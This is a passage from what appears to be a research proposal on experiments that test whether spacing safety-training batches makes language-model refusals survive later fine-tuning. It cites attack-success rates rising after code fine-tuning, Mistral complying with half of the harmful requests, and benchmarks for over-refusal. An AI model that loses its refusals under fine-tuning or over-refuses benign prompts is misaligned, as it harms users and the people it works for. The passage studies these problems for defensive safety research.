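Using the same set of seeds for every schedule can reduce this variation. In a reinforcement-learning experiment with three seeds, Lu and colleagues' two models lost 16.9 and 6.1 points of refusal, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.3. If the seeds had affected the models independently, the difference between their losses would have had a standard deviation of about 4.3. The standard deviation was only 1.0 when the researchers compared runs with the same seed. But matching seeds brought no such reduction in their main preference-training experiment, so an experimenter should not count on it.

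Five schedules make ten possible pairs, and testing all of them makes a false positive much more likely, so the experimenter should choose two or three comparisons in advance. To conclude that timing makes no difference, the experimenter should also decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, such as anything under 5 points, and check that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. Failing to find a significant effect is not enough. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a 95% interval extends more than 5 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would not meet this standard. The design in the last row could produce an interval narrow enough to meet it.

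### An affordable version

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment would be a good starting point. They trained adapters for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a single A100, a common data-center chip, and published their code and the models' responses to individual prompts. Those responses would also give a better estimate of disagreement than the 12% assumed above.

Llama-3-8B would suit the test better than Mistral, which complied with half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Training on 5,000 code-completion examples raised Llama's attack success rate from 5.8% to 30.4%, so schedules could differ in how well they protect refusals. The science questions could serve as the later harmless training. XSTest would measure over-refusal better than OR-Bench, because Llama already refused most of the difficult OR-Bench prompts.

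Running all five schedules with five seeds takes 25 runs, or 75 for all three versions of the experiment, and each run is followed by a durability run. A smaller first step is to compare only "all last" and "ten blocks", with a constant learning rate and the last safety batch at the same step. That takes ten runs and ten durability runs, and it directly tests whether spacing makes refusals last longer.

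If it does, a wider search could come next. Kotha and Liang made such a search manageable by describing each two-stage schedule with two numbers, the share of the target data saved for the second stage and the share of general data mixed into that stage. For safety rehearsal, the two numbers could be the share of safety examples saved for the second half of the run and the number of batches they are spread over.
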